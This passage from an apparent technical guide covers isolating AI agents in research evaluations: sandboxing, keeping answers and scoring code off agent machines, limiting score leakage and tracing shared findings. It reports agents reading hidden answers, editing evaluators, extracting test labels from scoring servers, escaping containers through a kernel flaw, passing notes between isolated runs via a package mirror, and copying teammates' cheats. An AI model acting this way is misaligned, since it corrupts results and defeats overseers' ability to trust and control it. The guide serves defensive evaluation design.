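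Lu and colleagues excluded the second meta-agent's strategy and its one descendant, so the system could no longer build on either or select one as the final strategy. The final strategy raised average accuracy on the exposed task by 3.0 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with an agent that had no evolved strategy. If it had descended from the exposed strategy, those gains would have been poor evidence that it worked on unfamiliar tasks.

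The researchers then gave each agent's shell its own mount, network and user namespaces. In the final configuration, the agent could write to its own folder and read part of the project. It could not see other runs, task scripts, data, logs, the paper, the example tasks or the home directory.

After these changes, meta-agents still explored the project but could not read anything in the hidden directories. Some listed the `runs` directory and saw only their own folder, and others listed `examples`, which appeared empty. Two also searched the filesystem for standard image datasets to use in their own small experiments. Their searches returned the paths of some library source files and then timed out.

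Lu and colleagues searched the recorded tool calls for paths outside each agent's workspace, apart from the Python environment:

| Agents | Transcripts | Tool calls | Flagged calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents adjusting the optimizer | 528 | 18,895 | 1 |
| Meta-agents | 20 | 949 | 12 |

The researchers inspected the meta-agents' 12 flagged calls by hand. For the other agents, they found no direct reads of another run, task scripts, data, logs or credentials. About one in 79 calls by meta-agents was flagged, compared with one in 18,895 for the others. The researchers don't explain the difference, but the meta-agents had a more open-ended job and so more reason to explore. The sandbox can't fully explain the other agents' low rate, because some of their early runs predated the file restrictions and the audit found no improper reads in those either.

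The researchers acknowledge that their configuration hid particular directories instead of starting with an empty file tree. Other paths on the cluster's shared filesystem therefore remained visible, and an answer stored there could have been readable. Information about the held-out task might also have reached other strategies through the project's shared archive.

The agents' code created another gap because the optimizer programs they wrote ran inside the training process, not in the restricted shell. The training software rejected certain operations, but the tool-call logs could not show every file the generated code might have opened. The illustrative server would have the same problem if someone ran the agent's finished script as `lab` to check its output. The script could then open `/srv/paper` even though the agent could not, so the laboratory should run the script in the same sandbox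 as the agent.

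## Keeping answers, version history and scoring code off the agent's machine

A sandbox can hide the reference answer from run 21, but the file is still on the same server, where a configuration mistake or a kernel flaw could expose it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation from July 2026 in which agents used a known Linux kernel flaw to escape their container and gain full control of the machine. It is safer to keep the answer off that machine.

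Answers sometimes stay on a machine even though the task doesn't require them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which an agent had to fix a bug in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. A copy of the repository under `/tmp` held the finished fix and the hidden tests. The agent ran the tests, checked that every file it had changed matched the official version byte for byte, and submitted the official patch.

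### Dividing the task's files

The first step is to decide who needs each file. SplitBench, the system that Houlamy and colleagues built for testing coding agents, has three categories. Public files go to the agent, files that run the tests go to a separate test environment, and expected answers stay with a trusted evaluator. For run 21, the division might look like this:

| Material | Location |
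|---|---|
| Dataset, methods description and blank results table | The agent's workspace |
| Script that runs the agent's finished analysis | A fresh sandbox, created after the run |
| Reference table and the code that compares tables | The evaluator's machine |
| Published paper, authors' code and earlier runs | Storage that neither sandbox can reach |

The harness then copies the public files into an empty workspace instead of linking to the originals.

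The answer is often mixed in with files the agent needs. *ResearchGym* took the code released with published machine-learning papers and deleted each paper's new method, keeping the datasets, older methods and scoring scripts. To check that it had not deleted too much, it put the method back and confirmed that the repository could still reproduce the published scores. It also inspected the remaining files for hints about the method. The deleted code can still be useful for scoring. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, the evaluator keeps the deleted code as the human solution and compares the agent's work with it.

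### Removing history and metadata

Several other benchmarks have had SWE-bench's problem with leftover git history. Adams and colleagues found later commits in Multi-SWE-bench and in containers built with the published code for SWE-PolyBench. SWE-bench Multilingual removed other branches but left tags that could lead to the fix.

After finding contaminated runs in its own benchmark, the software company Superconductor added a clean-up step before each run. It keeps the current branch and the history up to the starting commit, then does the following:

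1. Removes links to online repositories, and all other branches and tags.
2. Deletes git's temporary pointers to commits.
3. Clears the reflog, git's record of where each branch used to point.
4. Deletes every commit that nothing leads to any more.

The order matters because git normally keeps any commit that the reflog still mentions.

A simpler method is to export the files with `git archive` and start a new repository from them. Unlike Superconductor's method, this removes the earlier history, along with any answers in it. Agents in Cursor's strict harness likewise got a repository with a single commit. Without old commits, though, an agent can't look up why the code is written as it is. That would rarely matter for run 21, which starts from a dataset and a written description.

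Answers can also remain in comments, file names and saved output. A Jupyter notebook normally stores the results of each calculation next to the code, so a notebook that explains the methods may contain the final table. In one SplitBench task, a comment in the scoring code gave the winning chess move that the agent was supposed to find. An AI reviewer had approved the code, but when Houlamy and colleagues told an agent to attack the task, it found the comment.

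### Scoring the work on another machine

The evaluator should take as little as possible from the agent's workspace. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests agents on writing mathematics in a form a computer can check. Its evaluator creates a new workspace from a trusted copy and replaces only the submission file and the submission directory with the agent's versions, so the agent's other changes don't affect the score.

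Scoring becomes harder when the evaluator has to run the agent's code. *Zero2Repo* (2026), in which agents build software projects from scratch, copies the finished workspace into a fresh container without network access and only then adds the hidden tests, so the agent never sees them while it is working. But its code runs in the same container as the tests and could in principle read them or report a false result.

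SplitBench avoids this by running the code in one place and judging the output in another. In one task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns `"ace"`. Scoring works as follows:

1. After the agent stops, SplitBench collects the files it changed in the permitted directories.
2. It adds them to a fresh copy of the original environment, which has no network access.
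3. The evaluator sends in the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` without the expected result.
4. The agent's code runs and returns a value.
5. The evaluator compares that value with `"ace"`, which never entered the test environment.

Even if the agent's code takes over the test environment, it can't find the expected answer there, and a false report that the tests passed counts for nothing. (SplitBench makes an exception for tests of existing features, where it accepts the test program's own report.)

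Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each. They then ran 429 attacks on the scoring. The original evaluators accepted 230, and SplitBench accepted none.

They also had Claude Opus 5.5 try to pass the converted tasks without solving them. With access to the scoring code but not the answers, it succeeded in 42 of 168 completed attempts. Of these successes, 33 exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, and none came from a flaw in SplitBench. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens (small units of text) in a dataset, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the output file. In one attempt, the agent submitted a file containing every number below ten million. Moving the answer to another machine doesn't fix a test like that, so the evaluator for run 21 should compare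 each cell of the table with the matching cell in the reference.

### Why locking the evaluator is not enough

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested protecting the evaluator separately from protecting the test data. Their agents edited code for three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether sentences were positive or negative. Each agent used one of two small language models, TinyLlama or a Qwen model.

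Locking the evaluator meant computing the score with a clean copy of the scoring code from outside the workspace, so that changes to the agent's copy had no effect. Protecting the test data meant refusing any attempt to read it during training. Scripted attacks tried to defeat both protections in 120 runs per setting for each model, and the outcome was the same in every run:

| Protection | Changing the score calculation | Reading the test data |
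|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Evaluator locked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Test data protected | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

Protecting only the test labels or only the evaluator leaves an agent another way to cheat. An agent that has read the labels can train a model on them, and an unmodified evaluator will correctly report a high score. An agent that can edit the evaluator can make it print any score without the labels.

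Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents they asked only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluator in about half the runs, and locking it reduced the share of compromised runs from 50% to zero. None tried to read the test data. The study counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, so some edits may have been careless rather than deliberate.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25–31%, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to extra checks and more rounds of evaluation. In control runs, where the agent changed nothing, using both protections added only about 2%. A research run that spends most of its time on simulation or training would probably slow down by a smaller percentage.

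Neither model tried to read the test data, but this is not very reassuring. Both are far weaker than current agents and worked by proposing edits, whereas the agents in Gui's tests had a shell and searched the disk. The protection also ran inside the Python process, and Atinafu and Cohen warn that its log can miss files read by programs the process starts. Keeping the labels on another machine avoids this problem.

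### Limiting the network to named sources

Published answers remain online after a laboratory has removed its own copies, so some benchmarks block the sites known to hold the answers. *ResearchGym* blocked 160 web addresses for its five papers, including copies on mirror sites. *PaperBench* (2025), in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, instead listed forbidden sites and searched the logs afterwards. It found that 10 of 646 runs had used a forbidden site and gave those runs a score of zero.

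A block-list works only if somebody has found every copy. Filtering searches is also imperfect. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), agents predict the outcomes of published experiments and must search through audited tools. A tool still returned something that identified the source study in 110 of 1,300 runs, but those runs did not score significantly higher than the others.

An allow-list is safer because it blocks every destination that nobody has approved. Most research runs would need access only to the sources of software packages. SplitBench enforces its list with a proxy, which also checks that a permitted name doesn't lead to a different host.

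But the proxy can't control what an agent does on a permitted site. A package source may offer the software the agent is supposed to write, so *Zero2Repo* modifies the package installer to refuse it. In the OpenAI case, agents used a package mirror's shared credentials to build a message board for passing notes between runs. A laboratory's mirror should therefore be read-only for agents and hold only the versions they need. Installing the packages beforehand, as in the configuration for run 21, removes the need for a mirror.

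An agent can also reach the web through its connection to the language model. Some model providers offer web search that runs on their own computers, so the searches bypass the laboratory's proxy. SplitBench turns such tools off by default. Run 21 needs the same setting because its harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox.

### AUTOMAT and Collider-Bench

Two scientific benchmarks show how much an agent may still be able to reach after this kind of separation. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AUTOMAT, a set of 85 claims from materials-science papers. Specialists used information from the papers' authors to write a step-by-step procedure for reproducing each claim.

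AUTOMAT copies the claim, the paper and any supplied code or data into a temporary sandbox. The procedure stays outside, where a separate evaluator agent uses it to judge the finished work. The researchers also removed web addresses that might lead to the original code. The best of the five agents succeeded on only 53% of the claims.

The agent still has access to the expected result, because the claim and the paper contain it. The evaluator found circular reasoning in 4.7–22.4% of runs, depending on the agent, meaning that the agent had hard-coded values from the paper or adjusted its settings specifically to match them. These percentages are approximate, because the evaluator agreed only moderately with human specialists on such labels.

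AUTOMAT therefore hides how to obtain the result but not the result. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can carry out a complicated simulation, but it would not suit run 21, where the agent's table should be independent of the published one.

*COLLIDER-BENCH* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) sets ten tasks based on four searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. The agent simulates particle collisions, applies the selection rules from the original search paper and predicts how many events fall into each range of a measurement. It receives that paper, software tools and a results file with blank values. Its workspace leaves out the reference values, the evaluator's code, other tasks and earlier runs.

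But one of the tools queries HEPData, a public repository of numerical results from particle physics, and the instructions show how to download a table from it. Agents can legitimately use these records to check how a paper defined its measurements. Only the prompt prohibits them from copying the published event counts, which may be in the same repository or in the paper.

Faroughy and colleagues had a language model check where the submitted values came from in 364 runs. It traced them to a genuine attempt at the simulation in 87% of runs, found no valid result in 6%, and judged the values fabricated in another 6%. The fabricated values include invented numbers as well as copied ones, so 6% is not the rate of copying. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, produced most of the fabrications. In some runs, an agent turned to the published counts after its own simulation had selected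 no events.

A laboratory could block this route by replacing the live HEPData tool with a saved copy that omits the target tables, and by masking the same numbers in the paper. It would have to prepare these materials for every task, but it would no longer rely on the agent obeying the prompt.

### What a remote evaluator reveals

An evaluator on another machine still reveals something about the hidden labels each time it returns a score. Anthropic reports that Claude can cheat in research tasks by extracting test labels from a remote service.

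Suppose a test set has *n* items, each with a hidden yes-or-no label, and the evaluator reports how many the agent got right. The score can be any whole number from 0 to *n*, so it has *n* + 1 possible values and carries at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits of information. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the labels are balanced and independent of one another, they contain *n* bits in total. The number of scores *k* needed to determine them all must therefore satisfy:

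*k* ≥ *n* / log₂(*n* + 1)

For 1,000 labels, each score carries at most 9.97 bits. Since 1,000 divided by 9.97 is about 100.3, the agent needs at least 101 scores, whatever method it uses.

100 submissions may still be unsafe, because the bound applies to finding every label and an agent can benefit from much less. The bound also assumes that the agent starts with no idea of the answers, and an agent with a fairly good model has less to find out. Finding every label is harder when there are more possible labels. With ten equally likely labels per item, the same calculation gives at least 334 scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) similarly proves that, for someone with no prior knowledge, the number of scores needed for a given false improvement grows with the number of classes.

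Simple methods also work, though they need more scores than the minimum. An agent could change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which would reveal 1,000 labels in about 1,000 submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) demonstrates another method, which takes a majority vote over many submissions that each score slightly better than chance. On 1,000 items, the reported accuracy rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, although nobody had built a better model.

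Limiting the number of submissions and the detail of each score reduces the leak. The following figures are upper limits for 20 submissions on the same 1,000 balanced labels:

| What the evaluator returns | Most information revealed |
|---|---|
| Exact number correct | 199 bits |
| Accuracy rounded to a whole percentage | 133 bits |
| Pass or fail | 20 bits |

Rounding scores can't replace a submission limit. *The Ladder* (2015) shows that a majority-vote attack on a leaderboard still works when scores are rounded to steps of 1/√*n* or smaller, where *n* is the number of test items. For 1,000 items, that step is about 3 percentage points, so rounding to whole percentages would not be enough. An alternative is to report a score only when it beats the agent's previous best.

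Some scores, such as log loss, reveal far more about the answers than accuracy does. Log loss depends on the probability the agent gives to each answer, so an agent can give each item a different probability, chosen so that every combination of labels produces a different total. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) proves that a fixed number of scores can reveal any number of labels if the arithmetic is precise enough. The evaluator can still calculate log loss for the researchers, but it should not send precise values to the agent.

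The submission limit also has to apply to the combined total for all agents that can share results, because 20 agents with 20 submissions each could collect 400 scores. In one project, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude access to both a remote scoring server and a shared forum.

When an agent needs scores to guide its work, the laboratory can provide them from a development set and keep a separate final test set. *FrontierCS 2*, for example, scores changes during the run but holds back some workloads for the final evaluation. The evaluator should score the final set once, after the agent has stopped, and send the result only to the researchers. If they score 20 runs on the final set and publish only the best, the published score will tend to be too high because they used that set to choose the run.

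The agent in run 21 doesn't need a score while it works, because it has a description of the methods to follow. The evaluator can compare the finished table with the reference once, after the sandbox has closed.

### Answers the model remembers

No file policy can remove an answer the model learned in training. In the SplitBench attacks, 12 of the 64 false passes relied only on public answers the agent had remembered or found online.

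*ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, estimated how much models had memorised by preventing them from running code and requiring a best guess for every task. The models answered correctly less than 9% of the time. A laboratory could run this inexpensive test before choosing a task. But the test may miss some memorised results, and the paper warns that its figure is not a strict upper limit. A model could fail to recall a number when asked directly but recognise it when its own analysis produces something close.

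Requiring agents to disclose any recollection of a result, as *Science Prediction Universe* does, is also worthwhile, but it covers only recollections that the agent notices and admits.

Choosing recent work gives better protection. *ResearchGym* used papers from 2025 that probably appeared after the models' training data ended. Later models may have trained on those papers, though, so the protection may not last.

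The laboratory can also change the question so that the remembered answer is wrong. SplitBench does this for tests with random inputs by generating the inputs from a secret seed. For run 21, the laboratory could remove a random tenth of the survey respondents and run the authors' code on its own machine to produce a new reference table. An agent that repeated the published coefficients would then report results for a different dataset.

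## Separating agents from one another while letting them share findings

Moving the reference answer to another machine doesn't help if a second agent has already produced the same table and left it where run 21 can read it. A laboratory that runs many agents on one problem keeps producing results that other agents could copy, and it may want some agents to use them.

Agents reproducing a result independently should not see one another's results, but agents developing a forecasting model together can share them. A laboratory can support both kinds of work by giving each agent a private directory and each run a fresh machine, and by letting findings pass only through a channel that records who wrote and read them. It can then open the channel for joint work and close it for independent reproductions.

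### A private directory for each agent

Many systems already give each agent its own directory, but mainly to stop agents from overwriting one another's files. *Glite ARF* (2026), which describes a framework for research with coding agents, reports up to twelve sessions running at once on one Mac, each in its own git worktree. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) also uses worktrees, because copying a large repository for every agent takes too much disk space and time. Its agents are supposed to learn from earlier attempts through a database. But the worktrees share a store of commits, and a Codex agent reached a Claude agent's unfinished solution through it. The database doesn't record what agents read this way.

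Hiding files by name is even weaker. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes two agents that collect information when nobody knows in advance how much there is, such as the specifications of every desktop graphics card NVIDIA has released. The Planner writes a program to collect the items. The Evaluator estimates how many exist and writes a script to measure how many the Planner has found. Neither should see the other's code. If the Planner knew that the Evaluator expected 110 items, for example, it might stop searching once it had found 110.

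The first version of Forage hid the Evaluator's script from ordinary directory listings by starting its filename with a dot. While developing the second version, Xie checked the logs of a run on a research-level mathematics question and found that the Planner had discovered and run the script. The Planner then tailored its solution to the script's checks.

The damage extended beyond that run because Forage has both agents write down lessons for later runs. The Planner's shortcut became a lesson to include whatever the script looked for, and agents in later runs received it as ordinary advice. An agent could therefore benefit from the breach without opening the hidden file.

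Xie excluded the affected experiments from the results and gave each agent a private directory, so neither agent can see the other's code. The agents now coordinate through a shared interface that holds the collected data, scores, saved lessons and a document in which the Evaluator specifies the format it expects.

Some agents need one another's files because their tasks form a sequence. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematical research that manages this access file by file. Each agent can write only in its own directory and can read the earlier work its task depends on. For example, one agent splits a problem into lemmas, which are smaller statements to prove, and returns them in a file. A central coordinator then gives a checking agent only the file with the statement it has to check.

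In MechMath, an agent's work reaches other agents only after it passes validation and the coordinator approves it. File permissions stop later agents from changing earlier agents' work, so each version of a file can be traced to its author. The system solved 11 mathematical problems in two months of use, which is good evidence of its mathematical ability but little evidence of how well the file controls would hold against an agent trying to get around them.

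A laboratory can apply the same rule to research runs. An agent that analyses data may need the output of the agent that cleaned it, but it rarely needs another agent's attempt at the same analysis.

### A fresh machine for each run

Agent runs that never overlap can still share information through leftover files. The set-up in *Scientific Agents* shows how this can weaken a result, because only the working directory was cleared between runs. *Scientific Agents* gave agents 60 bioinformatics problems, with three runs for each set of instructions. Agents with long, profession-specific instructions solved 46.7% of the problems, compared with 56.7% for agents with a one-line prompt.

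Agents with the long instructions ran out of time or tokens more often, which accounts for much of the gap. But the study reused containers, so packages or temporary files from one run could also have affected another. The logs were too incomplete to rule this out afterwards, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. The study doesn't report any agent finding an earlier answer.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from workplace agents, uses a stricter procedure. Each run gets a new container with its own workspace, session, memory and audit directory. Before deleting the container, the evaluator exports the permitted output and the logs. If the researchers keep a container for debugging, they record this and exclude the container from later runs. On a single server, a new sandbox with its own temporary directory gives much of the same separation, as long as the agent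 can't change the installed software.

The harness may store an agent's memory outside the container, so a laboratory has to separate the memory as well. Askarbekuly and colleagues found that agents had written notes to "future runs" in persistent memory without being asked. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests how software agents maintain their memories over several sessions, creates a separate memory store for each combination of model, random seed, experimental condition, run and repository. Otherwise, an agent in one condition could read what an agent in another had learned, which would invalidate the comparison.

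Agents in separate containers may also be able to communicate over a network. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public set-ups for evaluating agents. In one, they passed data between two containers that shared a default network. The transfer was blocked when they disabled the receiving container's network, and also in another set-up that gave each run a separate network. They also found a scoring system that reused one workspace for repeated attempts at a task, so one attempt could overwrite another's files.

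The researchers made these transfers themselves, so the audit shows which routes existed, not how often agents use them. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 OpenAI case, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through the shared package service. A laboratory should therefore treat any service that more than one run can write to, including databases, caches and web applications with shared accounts, as a possible channel between agents.

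### Recording who wrote and read what

A shared directory with ordinary file permissions can hold findings, but it doesn't reliably show which run contributed or used each one. Tracking this requires a separate identity for every run. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents try to improve AI models, gives each run a key. Its shared services for tasks such as training and evaluation check the key on every call, so they can attribute each request to a run and track that run's budget. A store of findings could use keys in the same way to record which run added or read each finding.

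It also helps if agents write separate entries, labelled by type, instead of adding to one long document. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents communicate through a shared memory. Each agent reads the relevant entries, does its work and writes back a result labelled as an extracted table, a computed value or a note, for example. The researchers can then trace how an error in one entry affects later work.

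The same records can show whether two results are independent. The following log is an illustration, with four runs that analyse the survey on the laboratory's server:

| Time | Run | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 22 | Writes entry A: "Income is coded as −9 when missing" |
| 11:00 | 23 | Reads entry A |
| 12:00 | 23 | Writes entry B: "Drop 214 respondents before fitting the model" |
| 13:00 | 24 | Reads entry B |
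| 14:00 | 25 | Submits its table without reading any entries |

Call a run's sources all the runs that could have influenced it through the channel. To find them, list the runs whose entries it read before submitting its result, then add the sources that each of those runs had when it wrote the entry. In symbols, if *D*(*i*) is the set of runs whose entries run *i* read, its sources are:

*S*(*i*) = *D*(*i*) ∪ the sources of every run in *D*(*i*)

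Run 24 read only run 23's entry, but run 22 also counts as its source, because run 23 may have chosen which respondents to drop after learning how run 22 handled missing income. If runs 22 and 24 report the same coefficient, their agreement is weak evidence that the analysis is robust. Agreement between runs 22 and 25 is stronger evidence, because neither has any sources. Two runs that read the same entry are also not independent, even if neither read the other's work.

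This calculation is reliable only if the log is complete. If the runs can also read one another's directories, a run with no recorded sources may still have seen every earlier result.

### Why summaries also carry answers

A laboratory might let agents share summaries while keeping their logs and programs private. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which several agents investigate different hypotheses in separate workspaces, in a series of research cycles. At the start of each cycle, an agent imports the shared memory and the other agents' conclusions. At the end, it publishes its own conclusions, but its logs and programs stay in its directory.

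This arrangement suits joint research, but the lines of work stop being independent after the first exchange. The system can periodically archive and reset the agents' histories and memories so that old context doesn't bias new work, but it carries the best program into the next round to preserve progress. If an agent improved that program using another agent's conclusion, the conclusion still affects the program after the reset. RSI-Opt's shared archive posed a similar risk for information about its held-out task.

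Xie's experiments with *Forage V2* show that shared lessons can be useful but can also make results look more independent than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 first collected the NVIDIA data in six runs, as the store of lessons grew from zero to 54 entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, then did the same task six times without the lessons and six times with them.

| Average per run | Opus | Sonnet without lessons | Sonnet with Opus's lessons |
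|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.7% | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Cost | $5.05 | $9.40 | $5.13 |
| Rounds of work | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The lessons reduced Sonnet's coverage gap with Opus from 6.6 to 1.1 percentage points and its cost by 45%. They included advice such as which website blocks automated access and which tables are hard to read correctly. Sonnet started from a list of products based on the lessons and searched only for the missing ones, rather than spending several rounds fixing errors caused by those tables, as it did without the lessons.

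The experiment was small, and each run's coverage is relative to its own estimate of how many products exist. These estimates ranged from 265 to 411 across the three groups because the agents disagreed about whether to count variants separately. A run can therefore have higher coverage because it counted fewer products.

The last three Sonnet runs with lessons all estimated 266 products. Xie calls these runs independent and regards their agreement as the strongest evidence that knowledge transfer works. But in the final run, the Evaluator justified its figure partly by citing saved lessons that recorded earlier runs' agreement on 266. None of the six Opus runs had ended at 266, so the number probably came from lessons that earlier Sonnet runs had added. The agreement therefore shows that the agents adopted a consistent definition of a product, but not that three separate investigations found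 the same total.

The lessons can also weaken the separation between the two agents. After a run, each agent writes lessons based only on its own history, but the next Planner and Evaluator both receive all the lessons. A lesson about how the Evaluator measures success could therefore reach the Planner without any breach.

Forage never overwrites a lesson. If a later run disagrees with one, Forage keeps the old version and adds a new one. This preserves the record, but later agents can still read the bad advice. A laboratory can keep a permanent archive for its researchers and still withdraw a contaminated entry from what new agents receive.

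### Anthropic's nine research agents

The largest documented experiment of this kind in a research setting combined separate sandboxes with extensive sharing. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox. It could post findings on a forum, upload and download code, and submit predictions to a remote scoring server. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes and kept the important logs outside them, so that an agent couldn't delete the logs by accident.

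The score measured how much of the gap between the weak and strong models a training method closed. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

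Their best method also worked on two kinds of task that they had not used to develop it, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened coding performance. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement.

The agents also found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted:

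- In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher and choose that answer.
- In coding, the task was to judge whether a program was correct. Agents ran the programs against tests and read off the result.
- Agents grouped the programs by which model had written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
- Agents trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next.

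Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Agents also used the scoring server to extract test labels, but Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed the shortcuts only when the cap was extremely low, at about 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the shortcuts. This makes sense for several of the shortcuts, because an agent that can run a program to see whether it works doesn't need the scoring server to get the answer.

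When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they soon converged on a few approaches, even though they worked in separate sandboxes. Giving each agent a different, loosely described direction kept their work more varied and produced higher scores.

During development, Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing findings: a database with keyword search, a remote search tool, and a full copy of the findings in every sandbox. Local copies worked best, because agents could browse and come across findings they would not have known to search for. These preliminary comparisons were between methods of sharing, so they don't show how much better agents did with sharing than without it.

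Local copies make it harder to record what an agent reads. A remote service can log each query, but once it has copied everything into a sandbox, it cannot log what the agent opens there. The harness's command log can show some of what the agent read, although a single `grep` command may read hundreds of entries. It is safest to assume that an agent has read everything the laboratory delivered to it.

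### How cheating spreads through a shared record

A forum can spread shortcuts as easily as good ideas. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, whose design and predictions were fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

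The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to treat test inputs specially and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer for that test's input.

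In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The table combines results from several experiments, so small differences between its rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
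| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated had adopted the method but written its own code, so a search for duplicated code would have found nothing.

Vaid's two possible explanations are that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that the record simply gives them a method that works. There is evidence for both. When agents working alone with no example to follow were told that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and weren't told this. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them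 still cheated.

Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

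Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent posted a message identifying the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted into the record. Placement also mattered, since a note in the record beside an honest agent's code had almost no effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it.

The spread was weaker between sessions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This supports starting each run in a new session, but it doesn't make notes safe. The lesson that spread through Forage was about a particular script's checks, and the agents that read it could meet the same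 script again, whereas Vaid's agents moved on to a different problem.

Giving an agent another agent's full conversation may be riskier than giving it notes. Wu and colleagues gave agents an unfinished history in which another agent was about to take a prohibited action, then told them to continue. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% when they had an ordinary task. The histories came from a model modified to refuse less often, so these rates don't predict how often agents would pass on harmful plans in practice. The results are still a good reason to share finished files, as MechMath does, instead of transcripts.

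Models differed greatly in Vaid's tests. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

No honest solution could pass any of the programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating might spread less when honest work can succeed. The results are still a strong argument against publishing work to other agents as soon as it passes a visible check. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record is an obvious further step, although Vaid did not test it. A short description of why the attempt failed could replace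 the code.

### A channel for the illustrative server

Suppose the laboratory now wants twenty agents to develop a forecasting model from the survey data. The following example procedure adds a channel for sharing findings to the bubblewrap configuration for run 21.

1. Each agent saves findings it wants to share in `/work/outbox`, part of its own workspace.
2. A collector program outside the sandbox copies each finding to a holding area that no agent can read. It records the run, the time and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
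3. The evaluator tests any submitted program on hidden data, in a fresh sandbox. A reviewer checks the finding for reference values and prohibited shortcuts.
4. The laboratory puts approved findings in a numbered, read-only snapshot.
5. The harness gives each new run one snapshot and records its number.

The collector needs some care because it has more access than the agents. If an agent's outbox contained a symbolic link to a protected file, a collector running as `lab` could follow the link and publish the contents to every other agent. The collector should copy only ordinary files, not links. It would also be sensible to run it under an account that can't open `/srv/eval` or `/srv/paper`.

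One extra option in the script makes a snapshot available inside the sandbox:

```bash
--ro-bind /srv/findings/snapshot-12 /findings
```

The option has to come before the one that makes the root directory read-only, because bubblewrap needs to create `/findings` first. Agents can then browse a local copy, which worked best for Wen and colleagues, and the researchers can use the snapshot number to look up everything an agent could have read from the channel. However, agents don't see new findings until the next run. The laboratory could divide long runs into stages and provide a new snapshot at the start of each.

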